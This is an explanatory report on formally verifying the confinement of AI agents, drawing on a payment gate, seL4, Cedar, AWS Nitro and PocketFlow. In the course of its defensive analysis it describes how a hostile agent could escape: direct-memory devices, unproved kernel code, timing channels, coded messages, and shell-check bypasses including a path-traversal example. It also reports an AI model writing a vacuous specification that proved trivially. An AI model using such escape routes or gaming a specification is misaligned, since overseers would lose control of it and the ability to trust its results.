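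With an interactive prover such as Isabelle or Lean, a person writes the argument, and the prover fills in routine steps and checks everything. This works for any statement that people know how to prove, including statements about systems with infinitely many states, but it takes a lot of work. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a 1,673-line model of Cedar in Lean and needed 5,714 lines of proof for it.

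The parts of Cedar differ widely from that average. The part that decides on requests took 347 lines of proof for 897 lines of model. The validator, which warns in advance about rules that make no sense (such as one that checks whether one user is less than another), took 4,686 lines of proof for 532 lines of model. It is easy to prove that a forbidding rule always takes precedence, because that follows almost directly from how the model makes decisions. It is much harder to prove that no rule the validator accepts can cause such an error. While writing the proofs, the team found four bugs in the validator, including one that could have kept it running forever. Lean takes only about three minutes to check all the proofs and compile the models, so the team can easily repeat the check after a change.

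### From the model to the machine code

A proof about a model applies to the program that runs only if something connects the two. Refinement makes that connection by proving that the program can do only what the model permits.

For the payment cap, the model can be a single whole number, *paid*, that at each step either stays the same or rises by any amount that leaves it at or below 100. The model has no bits and no wrap-around. A proof that the repaired program refines this model pairs each state of the program with a state of the model, here by the condition *spent* = *paid*. It then shows that for every step the program can take, the model can take a step that makes the same payment and leaves the two new states paired. The broken program fails this test because when *spent* is 90 it can forward a payment of 200, and the model has no such step.

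Once a refinement proof succeeds, any safety property of the model also holds for the program, so people can study the model's few lines instead of all the program's code. But a program that refuses every request also refines this model, because the model always permits refusal. If the firm wants legitimate payments to go through, it has to add that requirement to the model too.

A compiler translates the programmer's source code into the machine code that the computer runs, and a faulty compiler could in principle turn the repaired test back into the broken one. A second refinement proof, between the source code and the machine code, removes the need to trust the compiler. Some configurations of the seL4 kernel have both proofs.

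The Cedar team chose to test the version of Cedar for real use against the Lean model rather than prove that it refines the model. This version is a faster program of 15,693 lines in the language Rust. Every day, computers generate millions of rules and requests, feed them to both versions and look for different answers. By 2024 these and related tests had found 21 bugs, ten of them through disagreements between the two versions.

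Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but judged that the available tools could not yet handle enough of the language. Proving a model correct instead was sensible for a product that changes often. Still, a customer who hears that Amazon has proved Cedar correct should know that the proofs are about the model, not the Rust code.

### Why the finder of a proof need not be trusted

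A proof of several thousand lines is too long for most people to read carefully, and with Isabelle or Lean they don't have to. Each has a small proof checker at its core that applies a fixed set of logical rules. A person, a search program or an AI model can propose a proof, but it must end up as a chain of steps that the checker can go through one at a time. In the payment proof, for example, the checker would check the step from *amount* ≤ 100 − *spent* to *spent* + *amount* ≤ 100. If a step does not follow, the checker rejects the proof.

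Finding a proof may take months of ingenuity, but a program called a checker can verify it mechanically. Users therefore need to trust only the checker, even if whoever wrote the proof was careless or dishonest. Checkers have had faults too, but a small program is much easier to examine than a large one. The seL4 developers cite Isabelle's small amount of trusted code as one reason for confidence in their proofs.

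Z3 is a large program, so a user who accepts its report that no bad values exist is trusting a lot of code. Some solvers can produce a proof of their result that a separate checker can confirm. Users of TLC also have to trust its code, since a bug could make it skip a state.

The checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people have to decide whether it is the theorem they need. A dishonest programmer could deliver the broken gate with a valid proof that *spent* always stays between 0 and 100. The checker would accept the proof because the theorem is true, so somebody has to read the theorem and notice that it doesn't cover the money.

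### Hazmat

Numbers in TLA+ are ordinary whole numbers unless the author of the model gives them a limit. Someone who modelled the broken gate in the usual way would write *spent* + *amount* ≤ 100, and TLC would correctly find nothing wrong with the design, even though the program would still let the agent spend 290 euros.

Hazmat, a free tool for confining AI coding agents, has a gap of this kind between its design and its code. According to Help Net Security's *Hazmat*, the tool runs the agent under a separate account on the user's machine and shares only the project folder with it. When a session starts on a Mac, Hazmat backs up the project, writes a sandbox policy for that session, switches to the agent's account and starts the agent, with a firewall rule already active.

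About 5.5% of Hazmat's code is a TLA+ specification. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Hazmat* (2026), which reproduces the developers' own description from April, the specifications cover areas including the order of the set-up steps, the structure of the sandbox policy and the safety of backups. A list of security tools quoted there gives a total of at least 44,795 states for nine specifications. These are sensible things to check. For instance, if somebody stopped halfway through removing Hazmat, a badly ordered procedure might leave the agent's account in place without its firewall rule, and few people would test every possible interruption by hand.

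But users install a program written in Go, which Help Net Security points out is a separate piece of work with its own bugs. The program has to express each session's policy in a language that Apple does not document. If it put the wrong folder in the policy, or if macOS interpreted a line differently than the developers expected, the agent might be able to read files that are off limits in the model. TLC's result would still be correct, because it concerns only the model.

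Hazmat includes a demonstration that does test the installed program, in which a confined command tries and fails to read a private key in the user's home folder. This is useful evidence about one attempt, but it doesn't show that the program matches the specification. The project's one-line summary still ends with "TLA+ verified", which a user could easily read as a claim about the program.

In their April description, the developers also warn that an agent can still send data to almost any web address over an encrypted connection. The design allows this, so even a perfect refinement proof would not prevent it.

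OpenClaw's developers warn that their models are not the program itself, that the two may diverge, and that the results cover only the states that TLC explored. They also note that the models' public repository was unreachable when they wrote the page, so outsiders could not get them there to repeat the checks.

Amazon tries to narrow the gap with a tool called PObserve. Brooker and Desai explain that it checks whether the behaviour recorded in a running system's logs conforms to the specification in P. With suitable logs, it would catch the broken payment gate the first time a sum wrapped round, but the bank might already have sent the money by then.

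### What the proof of the cap leaves out

Even if the firm closes this gap with a proof that extends down to the machine code, the agent could still spend more than 100 euros in a day.

One possibility is faulty memory. The proof assumes that *spent* keeps its value between requests. If a single bit flips, 90 can become 218, and 100 − 218 wraps round to 138, so the gate would accept a payment of 138 euros. Memory with error correction can repair a single flipped bit, but then the proof depends on that hardware working.

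The firm may also have chosen the wrong cap. Perhaps the owner wanted a limit of 10 euros and somebody typed 100, or the bank accepts several currencies and the gate, which compares only the numbers, treats 100 pounds as 100 euros. The theorem about the program's numbers remains true in both cases, so testing is still useful. The seL4 developers test even their verified code, partly to confirm that the specification describes what they intended. The firm could similarly try a few payments and ask the owner whether the gate did what she wanted.

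Finally, the proof assumes complete mediation, meaning that every payment goes through the gate, because *paid* counts only the payments that line 3 forwards. If the agent can pay by another route, it can empty the account without violating the invariant. If the agent and the gate run on the same computer, the operating system has to block such routes and keep the agent from accessing the memory where the gate stores its total.

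## Do proved isolation systems hold when they are attacked?

An operating system relies on its kernel, the part with full control of the hardware, to keep an agent out of the gate's memory. The kernel gives each program a table that translates the addresses the program uses into places in physical memory, and the processor applies that table to every access. If the agent's table has no entry for the place where the gate stores *spent*, no instruction the agent runs can read or change that number. The processor blocks the attempt and hands control to the kernel.

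Only the kernel may edit these tables, so one mistake in it can undo the protection of every program on the machine. Linux, which runs much of the cloud, has more than 40 million lines of code where such a mistake could occur. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a search that OpenAI ran in mid-October with an unreleased model. AI agents first picked out the 7% or so of the code that ordinary programs can reach and that matters for security. In 12 hours they found 2,308 possible bugs there. Other agents then built attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of a standard desktop system with its usual protections on. These attacks exploited 948 distinct flaws and cost about $1,279 per flaw.

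The count comes from OpenAI, which has withheld the technical details. In an early run, 20 of 200 claimed successes used a different flaw from the one assigned, and OpenAI then added an independent check. Even if the true number is much lower, a firm that separates the agent from the gate with Linux alone is relying on a barrier that a capable model can break cheaply.

The obvious remedy is a much smaller kernel. seL4, built by a research group in Sydney, has about 10,000 lines of code because it leaves files, networking and most other services to ordinary programs. Small size is not enough by itself, though. Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4* that people have found critical flaws in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, commercial systems that also have small kernels. seL4's developers also proved their kernel correct.

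### Capabilities

On most operating systems, a program can ask for any file by name, and the kernel checks whether the user who started the program may open it. An agent running under its owner's account therefore has all of the owner's permissions. On seL4, a program can use only the objects it holds capabilities for. A capability is a token that refers to one object, such as a block of memory, another program or a message channel, and lists the program's rights over it.

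The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, where programs can't write, so a program can't forge one. A program refers to a capability by its position, as in "send this message using the capability in slot 5", and naming an empty slot achieves nothing. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that programs can make only six kinds of request to the kernel. Five need a capability, and the sixth just gives another program a turn on the processor.

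The firm could put the bill-paying agent in one compartment, with capabilities for its own memory and for sending messages to the gate. The gate would sit in another compartment, with the bank password and the only capability for reaching the network, so the agent could contact the bank only through the gate. Moon and Varshney had to assume complete mediation for their agent framework, but here it follows from how the firm distributes the capabilities, provided the kernel enforces them.

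A capability for sending messages can also carry a badge, a number that the kernel delivers with each message and the sender cannot change. If two agents share a gate, the badge shows which one made a request, so the gate can keep a separate total for each. Bhattarai and Vu observed that the text reaching a language model has no unforgeable mark of its origin. A badge is such a mark for messages between programs, but it identifies only the sending program, so a request from an agent misled by a forged invoice still carries that agent's genuine badge.

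### What the developers proved

The first proof, of functional correctness, is a refinement proof like the one for the payment cap. It links an abstract specification to seL4's C code through an intermediate design. The team first wrote this design as a Haskell prototype so that it could run test programs on it. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle, and the developers rewrote it by hand in C to make it fast. They then proved that the design refines the specification and that the C code refines the design. They finished the proof on 29 July 2009.

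This didn't show that seL4 keeps programs apart, since code can faithfully follow an insecure specification. Later proofs therefore start from a policy that lists which compartments may read from, write to or send messages to which others. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe two proved properties that protect data from unauthorized changes in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Authority confinement means that no compartment gains more rights than the policy gives it, whatever the programs do. Integrity means that a compartment can change only the data the policy allows it to change. If the agent may only send messages to the gate, it can change nothing outside its own compartment except the gate's incoming message and whether the gate is waiting for one.

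Confidentiality means that a compartment learns nothing about another without permission. Schneider showed that no gate can enforce such a rule, but a proof about the kernel can establish it, because the proof covers all of the kernel's possible runs. The proof applies only to leaks through the kernel, so the agent can still hide a coded message in the order of its permitted payments.

Automated tools, including the solver Z3, carry out some steps of the proof that connects the C code to the machine code. Klein and colleagues therefore say that the result is not, strictly speaking, one continuous theorem in Isabelle.

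The policy also has to match the system that starts up. A small drone's mission computer can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced capability could open a path between two compartments. The developers wrote a program that sets them all up from a written description. When Klein and colleagues described it in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they had proved a detailed model of the program correct, but not its code.

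### What the proofs cost

*Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, reports that about 25 person-years went into the kernel up to 2009. That total covers designing, writing and documenting the kernel, proving it correct, and the new research, tools and libraries the team needed. The team estimates that doing the same job again would take less than 10 person-years. Neither figure includes the later proofs of integrity, confidentiality and machine code.

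In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof had 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of C covered. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and the developers have to update them whenever they change the proved code.

Testing and student projects found 16 bugs in the C code before the team began proving it in earnest, and the proof found another 144. Longer testing would no doubt have caught some of the 144.

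### Which processors the proofs cover

seL4 runs on many kinds of processor, but each proof applies to particular settings on particular hardware. The table below combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with more recent results from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* and from Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
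|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hosting virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, including hosting virtual machines | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, except an optional fast route for messages | No | No |

The row for 64-bit Arm is probably the most useful for confining agents. Most agents need a full operating system such as Linux, so the practical approach is to run both Linux and the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 confines like any other program. Until 2026, no version of seL4 that could host virtual machines had both security proofs.

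Many ordinary servers use x86 processors and run programs on several cores. The security proofs don't cover x86, and the seL4 developers list the multicore version as unproved. A firm that installed seL4 on such a server would get a carefully written kernel, but the theorems in the table would not apply to it. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not give you a verified kernel, and that running a verified kernel does not make the rest of your system verified.

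### The assumptions, and what an agent could do with them

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the proofs to apply to a real machine.

seL4's main proof does not cover the kernel's roughly 340 lines of assembly code, which are written directly in the processor's own instructions, although people have reviewed them thoroughly. Most of these lines switch the processor between the kernel and other programs, so they run every time the agent makes a request. A mistake there might return control to the agent with the kernel's powers still switched on.

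About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel. As in the payment cap example, the proof shows that every step preserves the invariant, but the boot code has to make the invariant true at the beginning. The agent isn't running yet, so it can't interfere unless it has earlier found a way to change the files the machine will next boot from.

The proved isolation holds only if the hardware works as its model predicts and nobody has tampered with it. A flipped bit could turn a read-only permission into permission to write, just as it could raise the spending cap.

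The processor also keeps copies of recently used table entries to save time. When the kernel takes a block of memory from the agent and gives it to the gate, it must clear the old copies, or the agent could still read and write memory that now belongs to the gate. The proofs assume that the assembly code clears them correctly. They also rest on a partly informal argument about the kernel's own use of memory tables. The developers worked out which conditions make that use safe and proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle did not check that the list was complete.

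Devices that write to memory directly are a more practical worry. Network cards, disks and graphics processors can bypass the tables that confine programs, so if the agent controlled the driver for such a device, it could use the device to overwrite the kernel. Many computers have a unit, the IOMMU, that restricts which memory a device can reach, but no proved configuration of seL4 takes it into account. The firm should therefore keep these drivers out of the agent's compartment and treat them as part of the trusted base. This includes the driver for the network card behind the gate, because encryption stops a faulty driver from forging a payment but not from directing the card to overwrite the gate.

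Timing matters only for confidentiality. Two programs that share a processor can affect each other's speed, so an agent that knew a secret could leak it by slowing another program down in a pattern that encoded it. The proofs do not cover such channels, but the isolation they establish would still prevent the agent from changing the gate's total.

Finally, the proofs depend on the rules of logic being consistent and on Isabelle having checked them correctly. The seL4 Foundation considers these assumptions the least likely to cause trouble, and that seems right.

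The Foundation argues that a list like this is a strength, because people can concentrate on a few small pieces of code instead of the whole kernel. This is fair for the assembly and boot code, which total about 1,500 lines, but the processor is also on the list and is far more complicated than seL4. The seL4 developers report no functional correctness defects in the proved code since 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unproved code, including the boot code and the parts that manage the hardware.

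### The HACMS trials

Those are the developers' own reports. The best-known outside test came from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) at DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA paid some engineers to secure two aircraft and a separate "red team" of professional attackers to try to break into them.

One aircraft was a quadcopter built from a hobby model, and the other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself. Each had a flight computer to control the motors or rotors and a mission computer to run the camera and communicate with the ground. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* reports that the red team easily defeated the original software on both. The team's methods against the quadcopter included hijacking its unencrypted radio link. The team broke into the helicopter within an hour, through configuration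 and memory errors involving other companies' components. According to Klein and colleagues, the attackers could then have crashed the helicopter or flown it wherever they liked.

The engineers replaced about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Much of the new code was in Ivory, a language that rules out many common memory errors. The mission computer ran seL4, with the camera software confined to a Linux virtual machine.

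Boeing's engineers first moved the helicopter's existing mission software, 87,000 lines on top of Linux, into a single virtual machine on seL4. Klein and colleagues stress that this step alone adds no security, because an attacker who gets into the virtual machine still controls everything that matters. Security improved when the engineers split the software up, leaving the camera software in a Linux virtual machine and moving communication, encryption and mission control into separate compartments, with new code written in Ivory. The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no proof like seL4's. The team accepted this because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

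The red team had the design documents, source code and analysis results, and DARPA says the team had six weeks to attack the modified helicopter. The team failed to break in. The engineers then gave the team full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, but the team still could not get from there into the rest of the aircraft.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew over Arizona while under attack from tampered camera software and an infected USB device. The camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The virus on the USB device tried to spread from the data logger to other mission software. Neither attack affected the flight. Klein and colleagues mention a safety pilot who never touched the controls, while DARPA counts two test pilots aboard. Cofer and colleagues say that the red team found no exploitable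 flaw in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft.

The attack from the camera's virtual machine is a good model of an attack by a hostile agent. The attackers had complete control of one Linux system, knew how everything around it worked, and could communicate with the other compartments only through a few channels. seL4 confined them, which is evidence that a compartment on a proved kernel can contain hostile software.

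It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from the proof, because the engineers also encrypted the quadcopter's radio link, replaced faulty components and rewrote important programs in a safer language. To measure the proof's effect, DARPA would have needed another helicopter with the same compartments on a small but unproved kernel. HACMS had no such helicopter, and one might also have survived six weeks.

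DARPA says that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their compartment. Klein and colleagues, who worked on the proofs, write more cautiously that the argument connecting the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal, and that much of the aircraft's software was not built using mathematical models and reasoning. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unproved. In its final report, the red team called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack", which is weaker than a guarantee.

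The attackers were people with a deadline, and their narrow goal was to disrupt the aircraft or take control of it. A group of AI agents can now look for flaws much faster, as OpenAI's search of Linux shows, although nobody knows whether speed would have helped against seL4. The trial also excluded radio jamming and assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even a command to crash. That assumption was reasonable for a military aircraft, but the bill-paying agent is itself an authorised user, at least for payments below the cap. In the trial, the camera software could still send false data to the mission controller, so the controller had to check everything it received. The gate likewise has to check every request from the agent.

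DARPA later took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacking conference, and invited attendees to attack it. *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*, an announcement from the seL4 community, reports that nobody succeeded. It doesn't say how many people tried, how long they had or what access they received. Without those details, the event adds little to the evidence from the six-week trial.

### Proved isolation in the cloud

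Most firms that use agents rent computers from cloud companies. A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on the same hardware, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has proved part of its hypervisor correct. Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that this part is available on all AWS servers that use the company's Graviton5 processors.

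The engine sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls all access to each virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices. A fault in the rest of the hypervisor should therefore not expose a customer's data. The trusted part is small for the same reason that seL4 is. AWS calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, although the proofs cover only the engine.

AWS used Isabelle, as the seL4 team did, to prove that the engine's code follows its specification, that operations on one virtual machine do not affect another's private data, and that observers cannot learn that data except through permitted releases. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, credits seL4 as one of the project's inspirations and reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who work on the same project, report about 330,000 lines by 2026.

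In the announcement, Mulligan states that the engine behaves as specified for all operations. But Chong and colleagues say that the proofs cover the main requests for creating, running and removing a virtual machine, and only some of the handling of memory faults and interrupts. The proofs do not yet cover the management of PCI devices (which include network cards) or the virtual interrupt controller. Saidi also says that the proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. On 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, seL4's proofs do not assume that the compiler is correct.

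Outsiders can't yet examine the engine as freely as seL4, whose code and proofs have been public since 2014, but Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs. AWS guards separately against leaks through shared parts of the processor. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, different customers never share the caches closest to a processor core.

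If a firm runs an agent in an AWS virtual machine, the engine makes it harder for the agent to break into other virtual machines on the same server. It does not protect a gate that runs in the agent's own virtual machine, because the engine does not separate the two. The firm would have to put the gate in a separate virtual machine and make sure the agent's network connection led only there. The engine's proofs do not cover that network rule. The same is true of Atoll, a cloud platform that the company Neutrality is building on seL4 to separate customers' workloads.

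### AI models and seL4

AI models have also helped to find flaws in seL4. When the seL4 Foundation announced version 17.0.0 in 2026, it thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems that the release fixed, some of which affected security. The fixes were to unproved configurations and to code in proved configurations that the proofs do not cover. The Foundation did not mention any flaw in the proved code.

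This is consistent with the proofs working, but it is not a controlled test. The announcement leaves out which model was used, how the search was done and how many problems Anthropic reported. The Foundation was also auditing the unproved code in particular, so fixes there are not surprising. Anthropic may have searched the proved code just as hard and found nothing, or it may have hardly looked at it.

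OpenAI found 948 flaws in Linux, while none have been found in seL4's proved code, but much of that difference comes from size. OpenAI examined 7 per cent of Linux's 40 million lines, or 2.8 million, and found roughly one exploitable flaw for every 3,000 lines. At that rate, a 10,000-line kernel would contain about three. A small kernel by careful authors could well have a lower rate, even without a proof.

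Comparing the proved and unproved parts of seL4 is more informative, since the same community wrote both to similar standards. The seL4 developers say that their unproved configurations have some defects, though fewer than normal software, while more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed none in the proved code. The comparison is imperfect because features such as multicore support are harder to write and might have had more bugs anyway. But it suggests that a capable agent's way out, if there is one, would be through the unproved code. The Foundation recommends that users upgrade to the new version, so a firm with a proved kernel still has to install security updates.

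## Can a gate be proved to block every forbidden action?

A kernel like seL4 can make the gate the agent's only route to the bank, but the gate may still let the wrong requests through. The code that enforces the rules may contain a bug, or the rules may forbid the wrong things. Moon and Varshney address the first problem by proving one small gate correct, without assuming anything about the AI model making the requests.

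In this proof, the gate is an agent framework, the ordinary program that takes a model's output, works out which action the model has requested, and carries it out. The proof uses a technique called havoc, which represents the model as a procedure with no body. The procedure returns an action, but the verifier may assume nothing about which one, so the proof must hold for every action that the framework's interface can express.

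### The soundness theorem

In each step, the framework starts in a state *s*, the model requests an action *a*, the framework produces an event *e* at its boundary with the outside world, and the framework ends in a new state *s′*. If the framework refuses the request, *e* has no effect. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) is a condition that is true of permitted steps and false of forbidden ones. For the payment cap, Π would be true if *e* is not a payment, or is a payment that leaves the day's total at or below 100 euros.

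The theorem relates a simple abstract model M, with policy Π_M, to a detailed model I of the program, with policy Π_I. It makes two assumptions:

- **Abstract safety.** For every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, …, each step of M satisfies Π_M(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*, *eᵢ*, *sᵢ*₊₁).
- **Refinement.** M and I start in matching states. Whenever I can take a step on an action *a*, M can take a step on the same *a* that produces a matching event and leaves the two in matching states. If M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

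Every step of I therefore satisfies Π_I, whatever chooses the actions. For any run of I, refinement lets us build a run of M step by step, using the same actions. Abstract safety covers every sequence of actions, so each step of M is permitted. By refinement, the corresponding step of I is permitted too.

The argument is short, and most of the work is in establishing the two assumptions for a real program. Moon and Varshney established both in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, so users don't have to accept either one without proof. Users still have to accept a further condition, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. It is complete mediation plus the requirement that every outside effect appears in the model as an event.

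### What the PocketFlow proof covers

The framework they verified, PocketFlow, has about 100 lines of code. A developer describes an agent as a graph of nodes, each of which does one job and returns an action that determines which node runs next. The verified interface has four types of action, and the policy enforces three rules: the agent may read files only inside a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

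Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. In four runs on two example agents, AI models wrote the specifications and proofs using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (fragments of words) per run. That is far less effort than the 25 person-years that went into seL4, but seL4 is about a hundred times longer and its specification is far more detailed.

Dafny then translated the verified program into Python. The theorem covers the detailed model, and Moon and Varshney say plainly that it does not cover the running Python. The trusted base therefore includes Dafny's verifier and compiler, the policy, the definitions of which states and events match, the small piece of code that turns the AI model's raw output into a typed action, and effect exclusivity. The theorem also does not cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running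 the framework inside a sandbox.

The three rules are also weaker than they may sound. The tool rule checks only which tool the agent calls, so it would not limit a payment's amount or payee. The reading rule requires each file's path to start with the workspace's path. If the check only compares characters, `/work/../private/keys` counts as inside `/work`, even though `..` means "go up one folder" and the file is outside the workspace. A proof would not reveal this problem, because the program would be following its rule exactly.

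### A rule with nothing in it

Moon and Varshney found a more surprising problem when they let AI models write the specifications. They had worried that a model that could see the program's code might write a specification that only describes what the code does, which the program would automatically meet. So they normally had the model write the safety property without seeing the code, and gave it access only for a comparison.

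Each specification also had to pass three checks before the final proof. It had to be valid Dafny, and two altered versions of the proof had to fail, one with its invariant reduced to almost nothing and one with a deliberate modelling mistake. If either had passed, the specification would clearly have been too weak.

One of the example agents retrieves documents. It keeps a list of the documents it has read and may read only those on an approved list. The specification template had no place for documents. It had a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools, with the rule that every entry in the first list must appear in the second.

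The model with access to the code detected that this agent's documents didn't fit the template, and it wrote a specification in which the list of tool calls starts empty and never changes. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" is then true in every reachable state, because the list contains no calls that could break it. Similarly, "every payment in the ledger was below 100 euros" is true of a firm that never records a payment.

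Dafny proved the rule even though nothing in the specification limited which documents the agent could read. The specification also passed all three checks, because they tested other parts of the proof. The model without access to the code did better by using the list of tool calls to stand for documents. Its rule therefore restricted something, although a reader would need to know about the substitution to understand it.

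Four runs are too few to show that hiding the code generally helps. The episode does show that a proof can succeed for a gate with no working rule. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that every rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. That would catch an empty list, but not a rule that refers to the wrong list. Finding that error takes someone who knows what the agent is for.

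### Narrow and wide interfaces

A proof covering every possible action is more useful when the agent can take fewer actions. Suppose the bill-paying agent can only open an invoice, request a payment to a numbered supplier, and ask the owner a question. It can't email the customer list to a stranger, because the interface has no action for sending email. The gate therefore doesn't have to recognise such an email as harmful.

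The theorem still holds if we add a fourth action, "run this command", which passes any text to a shell. But a permitted command can delete files, start a program or contact a server, and the proof shows only that the agent does these things through the approved shell. In Moon and Varshney's terms, the guarantee collapses onto the shell, so security depends entirely on whatever confines the shell from outside.

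Many coding agents can run shell commands, which their makers try to restrict by matching them against lists of patterns. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives two examples of how this fails. After a faulty update in March 2026, Claude Code checked only the first of several commands joined by `&&`, so a forbidden command could run if it followed a harmless one. And even a checker that parses shell commands perfectly can miss a one-line Python program that opens a forbidden file, because the file's name is in the Python code.

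Narrow tools also make some legitimate work harder. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that compiles bibliographies and must include only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. If the agent can add entries only through a tool that fetches them from DBLP and saves them in one step, it can't invent a reference, but it also can't write code to sort the results by year and has to read through them one by one.

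They solve this by letting the agent write programs in Haskell, a language whose type system tracks what each part of a program may do. The function that saves an entry accepts only values of a type called "Trusted", and the agent's code can get such a value only from the function that queries DBLP. If the agent writes a program that tries to save anything else, the type checker rejects it before it runs. In a test on 100 topics, this agent produced no false citations among 925, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 19 among 1,002.

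Zhou and colleagues also prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs still holds when those programs call AI agents, if the checker examines all the code the agents write. This makes a wide interface much safer, but it adds the Haskell type checker and interpreter to the trusted base, and somebody still has to design the types. The bill-paying agent, for example, might need an "approved supplier" type whose values come only from the firm's own register.

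*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues for narrow agents for a different reason, which is that nobody can write down precisely what an agent must not do if it can do anything. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and has three tools, for listing events, changing an event and sending email. Even this agent can cause harm without an attacker. If it moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment, it may tell the user's colleagues what the appointment is for. A gate could forbid email after the agent has read the calendar, but then the agent could not tell anyone about a change, which is part of its job.

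### Checking the rules for mistakes

A correct gate enforces whatever rules its owner wrote, so mistakes in the rules deserve as much attention as bugs in the code. In August 2026 Google released a tool that looks for mistakes in conditions written in CEL (Common Expression Language), a small language that cloud systems can use to accept or refuse requests. The tool translates a condition into a formula and passes it to the solver Z3.

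Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who assumes that every request will use either a low port or a high one. (A port is a number that identifies a service on a computer.) The engineer writes

`request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80`

where `||` means "or", and asks whether this is always true. The tool answers that it is not, and gives port 81 as a counterexample. In fact the condition is false for all 944 ports from 81 to 1024. One of them is 443, which most encrypted web traffic uses, so a sensible tester might have found the gap too. The solver finds it without having to think of the right port.

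In an example closer to what happens when AI agents maintain rules, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 only in production, the system that serves real customers. An agent tidies the rule and leaves out a pair of brackets. Because CEL applies "and" before "or", the new version allows port 443 everywhere. The tool compares the two versions and produces a request that they treat differently.

The tool can also check a rule against a requirement that a person wrote separately, such as "if the requester is not an administrator and nobody has approved the request, the answer is no". This is probably the most useful way to apply it to AI-written rules, because a person can review one short requirement more carefully than a long policy.

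Google's phrase "mathematical certainty" fits the port example better than some other cases. When a possible problem depends on a function the tool can't translate, the result is "Inconclusive". The tool examines nested data only to a depth the user sets. Google promises that every violation the tool reports is real, but for a gate it matters more that the tool never misses one. That depends on the translation from CEL into formulas, and in its announcement Google mentions no proof that the translation is correct.

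### What Amazon proved about Cedar

Amazon has such a proof for Cedar, its language for writing rules that permit or forbid actions. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the language was designed so that it could be translated exactly into logic. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) then proves in Lean that the translation is correct, so the analysis reports a problem if and only if a real request exists that demonstrates it. The proofs exposed subtle bugs in the translation during development. Users still have to trust the solver, and Amazon's service uses the proved version for prototypes and as a reference for testing its production code.

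Torlak also ran a demonstration tool on the rules of eight example applications and found possible mistakes in three. People had written these examples to show how Cedar works, so rules that busy firms write are unlikely to be much better.

Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties of their Lean model of the engine that decides on requests. They proved that forbidding rules take precedence, that a request fails if no rule permits it, and that every allowed request satisfies some permitting rule. They also proved that the order of the rules makes no difference, that the engine can safely skip rules that are irrelevant to a request, that rules the validator accepts have no type errors, and that every function finishes.

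The property about type errors matters for security because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Suppose the firm permits payments in one rule and forbids payments above 100 euros in another, but somebody misspells "amount" in the forbidding rule. That rule would cause an error on every request, so Cedar would silently ignore it and permit payments above 100 euros. The validator catches the misspelling beforehand, as long as the firm uses it and the requests have the form the firm declared.

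These proofs cover only the model, and Disselkoen and colleagues list several bugs in the Rust program that their random tests missed. In one, the code that decides on requests mishandled the `in` operator, which checks, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. The tests never generated a case that revealed the error. The developers fixed it before they published Cedar's code, but this kind of error could let a forbidden request through a gate even if its model is perfect.

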